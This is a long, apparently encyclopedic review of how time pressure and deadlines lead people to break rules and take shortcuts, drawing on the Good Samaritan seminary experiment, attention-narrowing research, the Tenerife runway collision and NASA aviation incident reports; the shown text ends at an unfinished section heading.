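# Time pressure and deadlines as causes of human rule-breaking and risky shortcuts

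## What time pressure, rule-breaking and shortcuts mean, and how they are measured

People who are short of time skip safety steps, break rules and walk past others who need help. Psychologists and safety engineers have studied this behaviour since the late 1950s, first in laboratories and later in cockpits, hospitals, warehouses and government offices. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to complete tasks in a series of steps. Few dispute that hurry and rule-breaking often go together, but it is harder to establish whether hurry causes the rule-breaking, and how.

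Suppose a nurse has ten patients to see before her shift ends, and her hospital requires her to clean her hands with alcohol rub before and after she touches each one. According to a poster from the Ministry of Health Malaysia, the whole procedure takes 20 to 30 seconds. At 30 seconds each, her twenty rubs take ten minutes. If her schedule has no ten minutes to spare, she is under *time pressure*, meaning that she has, or believes she has, less time than the task requires when done by the rules. If the remaining work loses its value once the shift ends, she also has a *deadline*, a fixed time after which finishing is worth less or nothing. If she rubs her hands for only five seconds or goes straight to the next bed, which on most days causes no visible harm, she is taking a *shortcut*, a way of finishing that saves time by leaving out or replacing a prescribed step.

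### Time required and time available

The simplest measure of time pressure is the time the work requires divided by the time available. A worker who has an hour to do six 12-minute tasks has a ratio of 72/60, or 1.2. She can shorten each task to ten minutes, drop one task, or finish 12 minutes late. She might also work faster than the 12-minute estimate assumed, though working faster tends to reduce accuracy. At a ratio below 1, she can follow every rule and still finish on time.

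*Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load* presents a model of mental load that uses the time an operator needs to process the required information, divided by the time allowed for a decision. In the model, this ratio determines both how loaded operators feel and how well they perform. Researchers tested the model on data from simulated air traffic control. *Operator work load*, a study of people using a large interactive computer system, found that the ratio for each subtask and the operators' own ratings of time stress were both significant, easy-to-use measures.

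The numerator in the air traffic model is the time it takes to process information. A study of rule-breaking should use the time the job takes with every prescribed step included. A nurse who stopped disinfecting her hands years ago might estimate her ratio at 0.9, when it would be 1.1 if she followed the hospital's rules.

Task times also vary, so an average can hide time pressure on some tasks. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* describes an experiment in which participants searched the literature for answers to clinical questions under limits of 3, 6 or 9 minutes. Earlier research had found a mean answering time of 6.1 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the experimenters expected the limits to create time pressure for 84, 50 and 16 percent of the questions, respectively. At the 9-minute limit, the average ratio of time needed to time available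 is only about 0.7, yet roughly one question in six would still run over.

Feeling rushed is different from being short of time. Someone can feel rushed when a task needs only 80% of the time available, or feel calm when it needs 130% because she has misjudged the work. A common measure of the feeling is NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) reproduces the item on time as "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" Researchers use the term "time pressure" inconsistently. Some reserve it for a limit that causes stress and call the limit alone a "time constraint". Others study the felt shortage of time itself, as in *Development and Evaluation of the Chronic Time Pressure Inventory*.

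Actual time limits and the feeling of time pressure can affect results differently. Hooftman, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Time pressure in diagnosing written clinical cases*, varied the two separately. They asked medical residents from two American training programmes to diagnose written cases, telling them before some cases that they had enough time and before others that they did not. Independently of this message, the actual limit was either generous or tight, about one standard deviation above or below the mean diagnosis time. The tight limit lowered accuracy (p = 0.044). Being told they had too little time made residents feel more pressed and less confident, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. A p value of 0.044 is just under the usual threshold, and failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that none exists. The residents also had no rule to break, so the finding may not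 apply to shortcuts.

### What travels with time pressure

Outside the laboratory, time pressure rarely occurs without other pressures. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, lists it among the conditions that make human failure more likely, separately from workload, distraction, competence and morale. Ten patients may be a heavy workload and still fit into an eight-hour shift. Fatigue can outlast the rush that produced it. Interruptions take up time, but they also make people lose their place in a sequence of steps. High stakes can frighten a worker who has enough time, and pay for output rewards speed even without a deadline. The air traffic model is partly inconsistent with this list, since it derives mental load directly from the time ratio. Even if that derivation is correct, fatigue and pay remain distinct from time pressure.

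Nurses on an understaffed night shift are short of time, tired and constantly called to other beds. If they skip more hand rubs, any of these may be the cause. *Stress at work can lead to accidents according to workers*, from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, illustrates the problem. RIVM had found that "psychosocial workload" is correlated with unsafe behaviour, accidents and near misses. But that term includes job insecurity, inappropriate behaviour and lack of autonomy as well as time pressure, so we can't tell from the correlation how much time pressure contributed.

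"Production pressure", a common term in safety research, is similarly broad. The American patient-safety site PSNet defines it to include incentives as well as open or hidden pressures to put production ahead of safety. A study of production pressure may therefore be mostly about what managers reward.

### Errors and violations

An *error* is an unintended departure from what a person meant to do or should have done, while a *violation* is a deliberate departure from a known rule, usually without any wish to cause harm. The psychologist James Reason, whose work made this distinction standard, traces his interest in violations to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes how the reactor's operators shut down one safety system after another, hoping to complete a series of electrical tests while they still had the chance. They broke the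 rules deliberately but seem not to have understood the physics that made doing so catastrophic, so their acts were both violations and errors.

Reason also describes violations that the job itself forces on people. British Rail forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. But some couplings were too short to connect except while the buffers were compressed, and the only immediate way to connect them was to stand between the wagons. Reason argues that organisations keep adding prohibitions after accidents until the work can no longer be done using only the permitted actions. A time ratio above 1 combined with a firm deadline creates much the same problem, because the work takes longer than the time available.

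A survey of drivers suggests that errors and violations are distinct kinds of behaviour. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, asked 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations. The answers fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. The researchers concluded that errors can be explained by how people process information, while violations must be explained by motives and social influences. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* draws the same contrast.

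Measured behaviour also gives limited support to the distinction between violations and errors. In *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training*, de Winter, Wieringa and colleagues (2007) analysed the recorded failures of 520 learners in Dutch driving simulators. They found two factors that resembled violations and errors, but together these accounted for only 11.9 percent of the variance. Quicker learners committed more violations and fewer errors. These learners had largely chosen their own speed, so the result does not show what effect an imposed deadline would have.

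According to the same study, the main difficulty is that an outside observer cannot see whether someone meant to break a rule. Traffic law treats driving through a red light as a violation even if the driver never saw the light. The nurse who walked past the dispenser may have forgotten, decided to save 30 seconds, or never been taught that the rule applies before contact as well as after it. An observer would record one missed hand rub in each case. The HSE warns that people often take mistakes caused by poor training for violations. HPOG's industry guidance, *Human error and non compliance*, adds to the confusion by listing "unintentional" breaches, in which someone has misunderstood the rule, as a type of violation.

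Hurry can plausibly produce both deliberate shortcuts and unintended errors. According to *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, an article on surgery, overbooked operating lists can lead staff to cut corners and to miss things. PSNet describes an anaesthetist who stepped in at the last minute for a sick colleague and accidentally took the wrong vial from the refrigerator. He had never made that mistake before and blamed being rushed and stressed.

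### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main accounts of how hurry might lead to a skipped step.

The nurse may not notice that the rule applies. Under stress, people tend to use fewer of the available signals, keeping those central to the task, an effect called *attention narrowing*. If she overlooks the visible dispenser by the door because she is thinking about the drip at bed seven, her omission is an error.

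She may instead notice the rule and break it to save time, because thirty seconds now seem worth more to her than a small reduction in the risk of infection. This is a *time-risk trade*, in which she accepts a higher chance of harm to finish sooner. Reason's list of the perceived benefits of violating rules includes saving time and meeting a deadline.

Hurry may instead change what she wants. She would have refused the same trade at the same odds an hour ago, but now reaching bed ten matters more to her and the patient's safety matters less. One possible mechanism is *goal shielding*, in which a person pursuing one goal suppresses competing goals. If she knows the rule and skips it anyway, this is also a violation, so classifying cases as errors or violations does not show whether she made a trade or her wants changed. To find out, a researcher has to alter the situation and see what happens.

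| Change or question | If she did not notice | If she traded | If her wants changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder at the bedside, with the schedule as tight as before | She cleans her hands | Little difference | Little difference, unless it revives the neglected goal |
| A faster hand rub or a heavier penalty | Little difference | She complies more often | She may comply more often, but safety still counts for less than it did when she was calm |
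| A rule that takes no time to follow | She may still miss it | Hurry gives her no reason to break it | She may break it more often when hurried |
| A question afterwards about the rule | She did not have it in mind | She remembers it and can give her reason | She remembers it and may not recognise her own choice |

The third row is the most useful for distinguishing whether people take risks to save time or because time pressure changes what they want. If hurried people knowingly take more risks even when doing so saves no time, the wish to save time cannot fully explain their choices.

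None of these tests fully separates the three explanations. A reminder may make the nurse think someone is watching, which raises the expected penalty as well as directing her attention. People often construct their reasons only when asked for them. Reason observes that violations which began as a necessity can also become part of a person's skilled routine. A nurse who has skipped the rub every day for months may not weigh the choice this morning, because she made it long ago. The three explanations can also be true of the same person on the same shift.

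### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating the effect of time pressure, because the researcher imposes a time limit and keeps fatigue, pay and the task the same. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* reports that in most such studies response time is the only thing that differs between the groups. *A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance* combined 827 effect sizes from 125 references and found that time pressure had a small harmful effect on performance overall. On perceptual and cognitive tasks, people under time pressure worked faster and less accurately. The weakness of these experiments is that they differ from real work, since volunteers usually have little to lose and giving a wrong answer on a screen is different from breaking a safety rule.

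A *natural experiment* uses a real-world rule or event that changed time pressure much as a researcher might have assigned it, such as a new legal deadline for an agency's decisions. The stakes are real, and people aren't performing for a researcher. But the event may have changed other things too. For example, an agency that receives a new deadline may also hire more staff, and the comparison then mixes the effects of the deadline and the extra staff.

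Researchers can also observe people at work, as van Harten, Niessen and colleagues (2025) did in *Time Pressure in Surgical Teams*, a case study in a Dutch academic hospital. Observation captures routine shortcuts that never cause an accident, but it does not reveal intentions, and people may follow the rules more closely when watched.

Incident reports often contain details that observation misses, including what the people involved thought they were doing, but they are written only after a bad outcome. The report on the anaesthetist's vial does not show how many other rushed anaesthetists picked the right one. Workers also leave some accidents unreported, and *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (2013) suggests that high perceived production pressure is part of the reason. If so, incident reports may make the most hurried workplaces look safer than they are.

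Surveys can ask about intention directly, but they rely on memory and candour. When Reason and colleagues found that women reported more harmless lapses than men, they noted that the women might simply have been "more honest". Using one questionnaire to measure both pressure and rule-breaking adds a second problem, because a worker who resents her schedule may exaggerate the hurry and then use it to excuse the shortcut.

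Reviews of research on safety at work suggest that researchers are still working out their concepts and ways of measuring them. Hashemian and Triantis (2023), in *Production pressure and its relationship to safety*, reviewed how production pressure affects systems that combine people and technology, and called for research on ways to monitor and control it. *The Role of Time Pressure on Procedural Performance* (2025), a scoping review in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, is more relevant to skipped steps. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied and usually does not estimate the size of an effect. This one still introduces time pressure as a "potential" contributor to how well people carry out procedures.

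Hashemian (2024), in *Production Pressure in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, set out to clarify and unify the concept of production pressure and identified the lack of ongoing measurement as a significant gap. He developed a measure that compares efficiency with safety outcomes hour by hour, and applied it at the Belgian railway company Infrabel. With hourly figures, researchers can compare busy and quiet hours in the same workplace, which they cannot do with an annual survey.

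## 1959 to 1978: narrowed attention and the hurried seminarians

The idea that hurried people fail to notice a rule draws heavily on a theory about emotion. Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, proposed that people use fewer cues as they become more aroused. A cue is any information in the surroundings that could guide what a person does next. Staal (2004), in *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, adopts an earlier definition of arousal as the level of activity in the central nervous system, on a scale from sleep to alertness.

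Suppose the nurse is setting a drip. She needs the label on the bag, the flow rate and the patient's chart, but she can also hear a radio and a conversation in the corridor and see the hand-rub dispenser by the door. When she is drowsy, she takes in a little of everything, and the radio distracts her. As her arousal rises, she uses fewer cues, losing those least connected with the drip first. She stops noticing the radio and sets the drip faster and with fewer slips. If her arousal keeps rising once the irrelevant cues have gone, she starts to miss cues she needs, such as the flow rate, and her performance falls.

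How soon performance starts to fall as arousal rises depends on the task. Someone watching a single warning light can become very aroused before she misses information she needs, while a controller tracking a dozen aircraft starts missing it at lower arousal. Easterbrook's hypothesis therefore offers an explanation for the "inverted U", the older idea that people perform best at moderate arousal. Staal traces that idea to a 1908 experiment in which Yerkes and Dodson used electric shocks to teach mice to choose a white doorway over a black one.

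If the hypothesis is right, the nurse would stop noticing the hand-rub dispenser at about the same stage as the radio, because both are peripheral to getting the drip running. She could then break the hand-rub rule while setting drips better than she does on a quiet day, and a supervisor who checked only the drips would see nothing wrong. Telling her to concentrate harder would not help, because she is already concentrating. Making the rule part of the task might help, for instance by fixing the dispenser to the drip stand.

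### Does stress really narrow attention?

"Peripheral" in this theory means unimportant to the task, regardless of where the cue is. *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) describes an experiment that separated importance from position by placing the main task at the edge of the field of vision. High school volunteers had to tell visual signals apart as quickly as they could, either alone or in front of an audience that was evaluating them. The experimenters compared three stages of practice and took the volunteers' pulse to check that the audience aroused them. If stress literally produced tunnel vision, the volunteers should have done worse in front of the audience, but if it narrows attention to whatever matters most, their performance should not have dropped, because the signals at the edge were the ones that mattered.

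The results partially supported the second prediction, but this is fairly weak evidence. The prediction was that nothing would get worse, and a mild audience or a small sample could also produce that result.

In *Selective attention improves under stress* (2003), Chajut and Algom ran a more demanding test that compared the predictions of three theories. The attention view, which is close to Easterbrook's, predicts that stressed people make less use of irrelevant information and so become better at picking out what is relevant. The capacity view predicts that stress uses up the resources selection requires, so people become worse at it, except with information that always comes readily to mind. Ironic process theory also predicts that selection fails, and that the information people are trying to ignore becomes unusually hard to keep out. In a series of experiments with two kinds of selectivity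 measure, selective attention improved under stress, as the attention view predicts.

In experiments like these, the experimenter decides what counts as relevant. At work, people usually judge relevance by the pressing task, so they can screen out a precaution as irrelevant. The capacity view also predicts missed precautions, but for a different reason, and it differs from the attention view on how well people will do the main task. A nurse who skips the hand rub but sets drips unusually well fits the attention view, while one who does both badly fits the capacity view better.

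Neither experiment shows that a deadline has this effect. The 1983 volunteers faced an audience, and Easterbrook wrote about emotion. Staal adopts a definition of stress that depends on how great people think a demand is, how well they think they can cope with it, and how much they think coping matters. Under that definition, a deadline that nobody cares about causes no stress, so it should not narrow anyone's attention. Staal also reports a complaint that researchers often impose a condition such as time pressure and attribute the result to stress without considering how people saw their situation. A time limit can make people less accurate simply because they have less time to look.

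### The seminary experiment

The best-known study of hurry and moral behaviour, Darley and Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), began with the parable of the Good Samaritan. In the parable, robbers leave a man half dead by the road. A priest and a Levite (a temple assistant) pass him by, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help. Darley and Batson saw several possible reasons for the difference. The priest and the Levite probably had religious matters on their minds. As prominent men they probably also had appointments to keep, and Darley and Batson imagined them "glancing furtively at their sundials". Perhaps they were also religious for the sake of what it would bring them.

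To test these ideas, Darley and Batson gave questionnaires about religion to 67 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. They reached 47 of the students by telephone and scheduled them for a second session, which they ran over three days in December 1970. They excluded four students who had become suspicious and three for whom the procedure had gone wrong, which left 40 for the analysis.

Each student came to a building alone and learned that he would record a talk of three to five minutes. Some read the parable and were to speak about it. Others read a passage about which jobs seminary graduates enjoy and do well. An assistant then explained that space was limited, drew a map and sent the student to an office in the next building.

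The assistant's parting words created the hurry. The assistant told some students, "Oh, you're late. They were expecting you a few minutes ago." Others heard that everything was ready and they should go right over. The least hurried heard that no one would be ready for them for a few minutes, but they might as well head over.

On the way, each student went through an alley where a shabbily dressed man sat slumped in a doorway with his head down and his eyes closed. The man coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. If the student stopped, the man said that he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and only needed to rest.

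The man worked for the experimenters, and he rated each student's response without knowing which instructions the student had heard. Students scored 0 if they failed to notice that the man might be in need, and 1 if they noticed but didn't offer help. They scored 2 for helping indirectly, such as by telling the assistant in the next building, 3 for stopping to ask if he needed help, and 4 for taking him inside. They scored 5 if they would not leave him or insisted on taking him somewhere else, for coffee or to the infirmary.

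Sixteen of the 40 students gave some kind of help: 63 percent of the unhurried, 45 percent of the intermediate group and 10 percent of those who thought they were late. Only one set of group sizes fits the published averages, and the table includes those sizes.

| | Not hurried | Intermediate | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, parable talk | 3.8 (5 students) | 2.0 (10 students) | 1.0 (4 students) |
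| Average score, jobs talk | 1.7 (3 students) | 1.7 (12 students) | 0.5 (6 students) |
| Students who gave any help | 5 of 8 | 10 of 22 | 1 of 10 |

None of the three measures of religiosity predicted who would help. Among the 16 students who did help, those who saw religion as a continuing search for meaning were less likely to press help on a man who said he was all right. Darley and Batson suggested that the situation largely controls the instant decision to help or not, and that personality has more time to affect how people help. This explanation is best treated as a guess, because the pattern appeared in so few people and after several other comparisons had shown nothing.

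### How much forty students can show

The hurry result is much less secure than its fame suggests. Five of 8 unhurried students helped, compared with 1 of 10 hurried ones. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p value of about 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the probability of a difference at least this extreme if hurry had no effect. If one more hurried student had helped, the p value would have been about 0.15. The 10 percent helping rate among hurried students is also very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

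Darley and Batson's own tests used all 40 students, which makes them more powerful than a comparison of the two extreme groups. Hurry was significantly related to the graded scores (p < 0.05) and, with the unhurried and intermediate groups combined, to whether students helped at all. A rank correlation, which does not assume that the steps on the scale are equal, gave −0.38 (p < 0.001). The evidence therefore does not depend entirely on one student. Still, the study needs repeating because one student could weaken the result this much, and the seven students whom the researchers left out could have strengthened or weakened it.

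The experimenters also made a mistake in assigning students to conditions, which left 22 in the intermediate group. They report it in a footnote and point out that it worked against their prediction about hurry. That is fair as far as statistical power goes, since the extra students would have been more useful in the extreme groups. But they do not explain in the footnote how the mistake happened, and random assignment is what justifies treating the groups as alike in everything except hurry.

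Ten of the 19 students assigned to talk about the parable helped (53 percent), compared with six of the 21 assigned to talk about jobs (29 percent). The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.11 on the graded scores), but that is hardly evidence that the parable had no effect, because in a study this small it could nearly double the rate of helping and still fall short of significance. Darley and Batson acknowledged that the results leaned towards an effect, but a few lines later they wrote that "Thinking about the Good Samaritan did not increase helping behavior". People who retell the study often say, too, that the topic of the talk made no difference.

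In a 1975 comment, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected to this conclusion on Bayesian grounds. A significance test measures only how surprising the data would be if the talk had no effect, whereas a Bayesian analysis compares how well each competing hypothesis predicts the data and shifts belief towards the one that predicts them better.

Suppose one hypothesis is that 40 percent of students help whatever they have been reading, and the other is that 50 percent help after the parable and 30 percent after the jobs text. The actual counts are about three times as probable under the second hypothesis, but this comparison makes it look stronger than it should because its rates happen to be close to the results. If we instead spread our belief evenly over all the pairs of rates in which the parable raises helping, and allow any single rate under the no-effect hypothesis, the ratio drops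 to about two. That is weak evidence that the parable had an effect. Someone who already expected the parable to influence seminarians should become slightly more confident that it did.

The study's most famous detail is Darley and Batson's report that on several occasions a student on his way to speak about the Good Samaritan "literally stepped over the victim". Only four students were both assigned the parable and told they were late. The report may be accurate, but it can describe very few people, and it doesn't show how often people in a hurry fail to act on a recent reminder to help.

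### Failing to see him, or being torn

Darley and Batson offered two explanations for why the hurried students kept going, and thought that each was true of some of them.

Darley and Batson suggested that some students had not realised at the time that the man might need help. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them mentioned him as possibly in need, but only on reflection. In their view, hurry had delayed either the students' understanding of what they saw or the sympathy that would normally go with it, so these students did not realise they had a moral choice to make. Darley and Batson compared this to what the psychologist Edward Tolman called the "narrowing of the cognitive map". It also resembles Easterbrook's hypothesis, with getting to the office next door as the central task and the man in the doorway as a peripheral cue.

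Other students seemed to have noticed him and decided not to stop. They looked aroused and anxious when they arrived. Darley and Batson pointed out that these students were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so stopping meant letting someone else down, and concluded that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain the failure to stop.

The published scores suggest that each explanation might cover roughly half of the hurried students who did not help. The four hurried students with the parable scored four points in total, and the six with the jobs talk scored three. One of the ten helped, and so scored at least 2. Given these totals, four to six of the nine non-helpers must have scored 0, for failing to notice a possible need, and the other three to five must have scored 1, for noticing but offering nothing.

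We can't work out the same split for the unhurried students from the averages, so we can't tell whether hurry made students less likely to notice. The scores are also uncertain, because the experimenters sometimes had to use the questionnaire after the talk to decide between a 0 and a 1. A student who had knowingly walked past a sick man might well prefer to say that he hadn't realised.

The seminarians' anxiety is harder to fake, and earlier experiments described by the philosopher John Doris in *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, suggest how to interpret it. In one, Bibb Latané and Darley let artificial smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Only 10 percent of students reported the smoke when they sat with two people who ignored it, compared with 75 percent of those who sat alone. In another experiment, students heard what sounded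 like someone having a seizure over an intercom. All of those who believed they were the only listener intervened, but only 62 percent did so when they thought others were listening too. Students who ignored the smoke seemed relaxed, because the others' calm had persuaded them that nothing was wrong. Those who failed to respond to the seizure seemed agitated, apparently because they knew that something was wrong. This suggests that the anxious seminarians also knew that something was wrong when they walked past.

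Doris doubts that a duty to the experimenter could have mattered much to the students, since they were earning $2.50 in total and had only just met the man they were supposedly helping. He thinks the pressure was trivial compared with the need to check on someone who might be seriously ill, and that this disproportion makes the result disturbing. He adds that a man lying in a doorway must have been an unusual sight in Princeton in 1970, so the students had good reason to think something was wrong.

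That last point fits the study's design poorly, because Darley and Batson deliberately made the man ambiguous. He might have been drunk or even dangerous. A student who was unsure about the man but sure that someone was waiting for him had a better excuse than Doris allows.

Batson and colleagues returned to these explanations in a 1978 paper, *Failure to help when in a hurry: callousness or conflict?* One way to decide between them is to vary how much the experimenter is relying on the student. If hurry makes people callous, it should reduce helping however much the experimenter is relying on the student. If he is torn between two duties, hurry should reduce helping mainly when the experimenter is relying on him.

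Such a comparison would not rule out narrowed attention, however. If stress depends partly on how much people think it matters to cope, as in the definition Staal uses, then an important appointment should narrow attention more than an unimportant one. Conflict and narrowed attention therefore both predict less helping when arriving matters more. To separate them, an experimenter would need to know what the students noticed as they passed.

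The seminary experiment also differs from most rule-breaking at work. No written rule required the students to stop, and those who kept going put one person's needs before another's, whereas the nurse who skips her hand rub may just want to finish. Because stopping takes time, the experiment cannot show whether hurry would also change behaviour that takes no time. A student may have been weighing two duties, or he may have cared less about the stranger while pursuing another goal, as later work on goal shielding would suggest.

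### Later checks

The 1973 numbers have long been used in teaching. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, presents the experiment in a lesson whose graph reproduces values from the original article. The lesson adds no new data, though viewers could easily mistake it for a second experiment with the same outcome.

A later study, *Who helps the Samaritan*, again tested whether a moral reminder leads people to help, but without the hurry. Christian undergraduates read kindly verses attributed either to the Bible or to American statesmen, or quotations unrelated to kindness. Someone then dropped a pile of envelopes nearby. The reading did not affect how often students helped when that person was not wearing a hijab, but it did when the person was wearing one. A moral reminder may therefore work for some people in need and not for others. The earlier study could not have shown this, because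 it had only 40 seminarians and one man in a doorway.

Lefevor, Fowers and colleagues (2017), in *To what degree do situational influences explain spontaneous helping behaviour*, combined 286 effects from experiments with 46,705 participants. They compared situations designed to encourage or discourage help with control groups. The situations shifted how often people helped in the expected directions, but people often helped even when the situation discouraged it, and many failed to help when it encouraged them. Similarly, three of the eight unhurried students in the seminary study offered no help. The meta-analysis covers many kinds of situation, so its overall result does not measure the effect of hurry specifically. But it is evidence against the claim that hurry, or any other feature of a situation, determines by itself whether someone will help.

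Zha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested hurry more directly than the seminary study, and with almost four times as many participants. In *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children's helping*, they randomly assigned 153 Chinese children aged four to six to hear one of two recordings. One had a fast alarm, a voice saying that their ride was leaving in ten seconds and they needed to hurry, and then a countdown. The other had a calm alarm, a voice saying that their ride would not come for a long time, and then a count upwards.

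The experimenter then knocked over a box of 12 crayons, apparently by accident, and went on tidying the desk for 20 seconds. If the child did nothing, she began slowly picking up the crayons while muttering about her clumsiness. Children scored 1 for helping without this prompt, 0.5 for helping after it, and 0 for never helping. The hurried children averaged about 0.45 and the others 0.70 (p < 0.001).

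Hurry seems to have reduced helping by about the same amount at all three ages Zha and colleagues studied, so their results give little support to their conclusion that six-year-olds resist time pressure better than younger children do. Hurry lowered the average score by 0.26 among both four- and five-year-olds and by 0.23 among six-year-olds. The drop was significant in the two younger groups (p = 0.029 and p = 0.033) and narrowly missed significance in the oldest (p = 0.066), but a test of whether the effect varied with age found no sign that it did (p = 0.982). As with the parable and the jobs talk, a nonsignificant result was treated as evidence of no effect.

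It is less clear why hurry reduces helping. Zha and colleagues argue that helping depends on slow, deliberate thought, which time pressure interrupts. Their experiment on hurry measured helping, not what the children noticed or thought about, so the explanation goes beyond the data. *Under what circumstances is helping an impulse* presents evidence against this explanation. In two studies with 170 people in China, those whom the researchers led to rely on intuition helped more. Experiments with cooperation games under time limits have also produced conflicting results.

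The timing of the children's experiment makes it less likely that the children simply skipped helping to save time. The countdown had finished before the crayons fell, and the experimenter had just said that she would tidy up and then take the child back to the classroom, so ignoring the crayons would not have helped anyone catch a ride. Perhaps the children did not follow the story closely and still felt that they had to leave. The fast alarm may also have unsettled them, or the calm voice may have made the other group more helpful than usual. A third group that heard no recording would have shown whether hurry reduced helping or reassurance increased it.

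## Since 1977: hurry in aviation and spaceflight

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident. The captain who caused it was short of time, and investigators have since examined the role of hurry in many other accidents and incidents.

### The Tenerife collision

Both aircraft had been heading for Las Palmas, on a neighbouring island, when a bomb exploded in the terminal there and much of the traffic diverted to Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked part of the taxiway, so departing flights had to taxi along the runway. A KLM 747 taxied to the end, turned round and prepared to take off. A Pan Am 747 was still on the runway, its crew looking for their exit, and low cloud hid the two aircraft from each other and from the control tower.

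The KLM crew were nearing a legal limit on their working hours. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, Dutch captains had until recently had wide discretion to extend a crew's working day. New rules forbade this and exposed captains to prosecution. Calculating the limit had also become too complicated to do in the cockpit, so the captain radioed KLM's office in Amsterdam. The office told him that there would probably be no problem if he took off before a certain time, which gave him a deadline but left him unsure how firm it was.

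The weather was a second source of pressure. Visibility on the runway fell from at least 2 kilometres to 300 metres within 12 minutes. If it stayed too low, the captain would have to wait, which would use up his remaining duty hours. He had already tried to save time by loading 55,500 litres of fuel for a 25-minute flight, apparently to avoid a queue at Las Palmas. He expected refuelling to take about half an hour, and meanwhile his aircraft blocked Pan Am's way out.

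An airliner needs a clearance for its route and a separate clearance to take off. When the captain was in position, his copilot pointed out that they had no route clearance, and the captain told him to ask for it. The controller read out the route. While the copilot was still repeating it back, the captain released the brakes and opened the throttles. The copilot ended with "we're now at take-off", which the controller seems to have understood as "in position for take-off".

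The controller told KLM to stand by, but at the same moment Pan Am radioed that it was still on the runway, and the overlap produced a whistle in the KLM cockpit. Seconds later the KLM crew could hear Pan Am promise to report when it was clear. The flight engineer asked whether Pan Am had left the runway. The captain replied emphatically that it had, and about 13 seconds later the two aircraft collided.

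*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, 1978) lists the captain's take-off without clearance as part of the fundamental cause, along with his failure to stand by, his failure to stop when Pan Am reported its position, and his answer to the engineer. The report lists the working-hours limit first among the factors that "possibly contributed". The others include the fast-moving cloud, the overlapping radio calls, the copilot's ambiguous wording, the unusual congestion and Pan Am's failure to leave the runway at the third exit.

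The captain's take-off was probably an error rather than a violation. He knew he needed a take-off clearance, because he had just told the copilot to request one, but he may have mistaken the route clearance for it, since that contained the words "right turn after takeoff". His reply to the engineer also suggests that he believed the runway was empty. The investigators thought the crew had become so fixed on the thickening fog that they took in less of what they heard, which resembles attention narrowing, but nobody aboard the KLM aircraft survived to confirm these explanations.

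### Crews who reported their own hurry

As the cloud closed in, the KLM captain told his crew, "Hurry, or else it will close again completely." McElhatton and Drew (1993) quote the remark in *'Hurry-up' Syndrome Identified as a Causal Factor In Aviation Safety Incidents*, then turn to less disastrous cases. These came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and other aviation workers voluntarily report hazards and mistakes. A search for words such as "hurry", "rush" and "late" found 1,142 detailed reports, about 3 percent of the total. McElhatton and Drew analysed 125 of them, all from airline or commuter flights with at least two pilots.

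In 79 of the 125 reports (63 percent), the mistake began during preparation for the flight, and in another 34 (27 percent) while the aircraft taxied out. The incident itself often came later, most commonly during take-off (41 reports), followed by taxiing out. Sixty crews deviated from a federal rule or an instruction from air traffic control, 26 deviated from company policy or procedure, and 13 made fuel errors, such as leaving with too little.

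McElhatton and Drew offer a plausible explanation for why so many mistakes began at the gate. In flight, one step usually leads to the next. For example, a pilot applies power, then checks the engines and then the aircraft's speed. Before departure, pilots may have to deal with the weather, fuel, paperwork, repairs and de-icing at about the same time, in no fixed order. They are also often apart, so they are less able to catch each other's mistakes. Some crews may still be finishing this work when they start to taxi.

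The pressure came mostly from earlier delays and from people on the ground. Sixty-one reports mentioned lost time the crew was trying to make up, 31 mentioned pressure from gate agents or ground crew, and 17 mentioned pressure from colleagues. Only one mentioned pressure from a supervisor. Management could still have contributed, because gate agents are under pressure to get flights away on time and American airlines' punctuality figures are public.

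McElhatton and Drew classified 60 percent of the mistakes as things done wrongly and 38 percent as things left out. The count printed beside the second figure is 24 of 128, which is 19 percent. The 24 is probably a misprint for 49, which would make the percentage correct and leave only a couple of cases outside the two categories. The version McElhatton and Drew (1993) published in NASA's bulletin also gives 38 percent. With either count, hurried crews more often did something wrongly than left it out. These categories do not separate errors from violations.

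Distraction was a factor in 47 percent of the reports, which gives some support to the idea that hurried people fail to notice what they should do. McElhatton and Drew's advice follows from this, though they did not test whether it works. They tell pilots to slow down when they feel rushed, do one task at a time, put off paperwork until a quieter phase, and keep strictly to checklists. They tell crews to restart any interrupted procedure from the beginning. They also suggest calmly explaining the likely consequences of hurried mistakes to whoever is applying the pressure, and they want airlines to give preflight work more structure.

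Like the report on the anaesthetist's vial, these reports cannot show how dangerous hurry is, because they leave out hurried flights that went well and problems on unhurried flights. Ninety percent of the mistakes began at the gate or on the taxiway, perhaps only because crews hurry most there. Pilots may also blame hurry to excuse their mistakes.

### Late flights among the accidents

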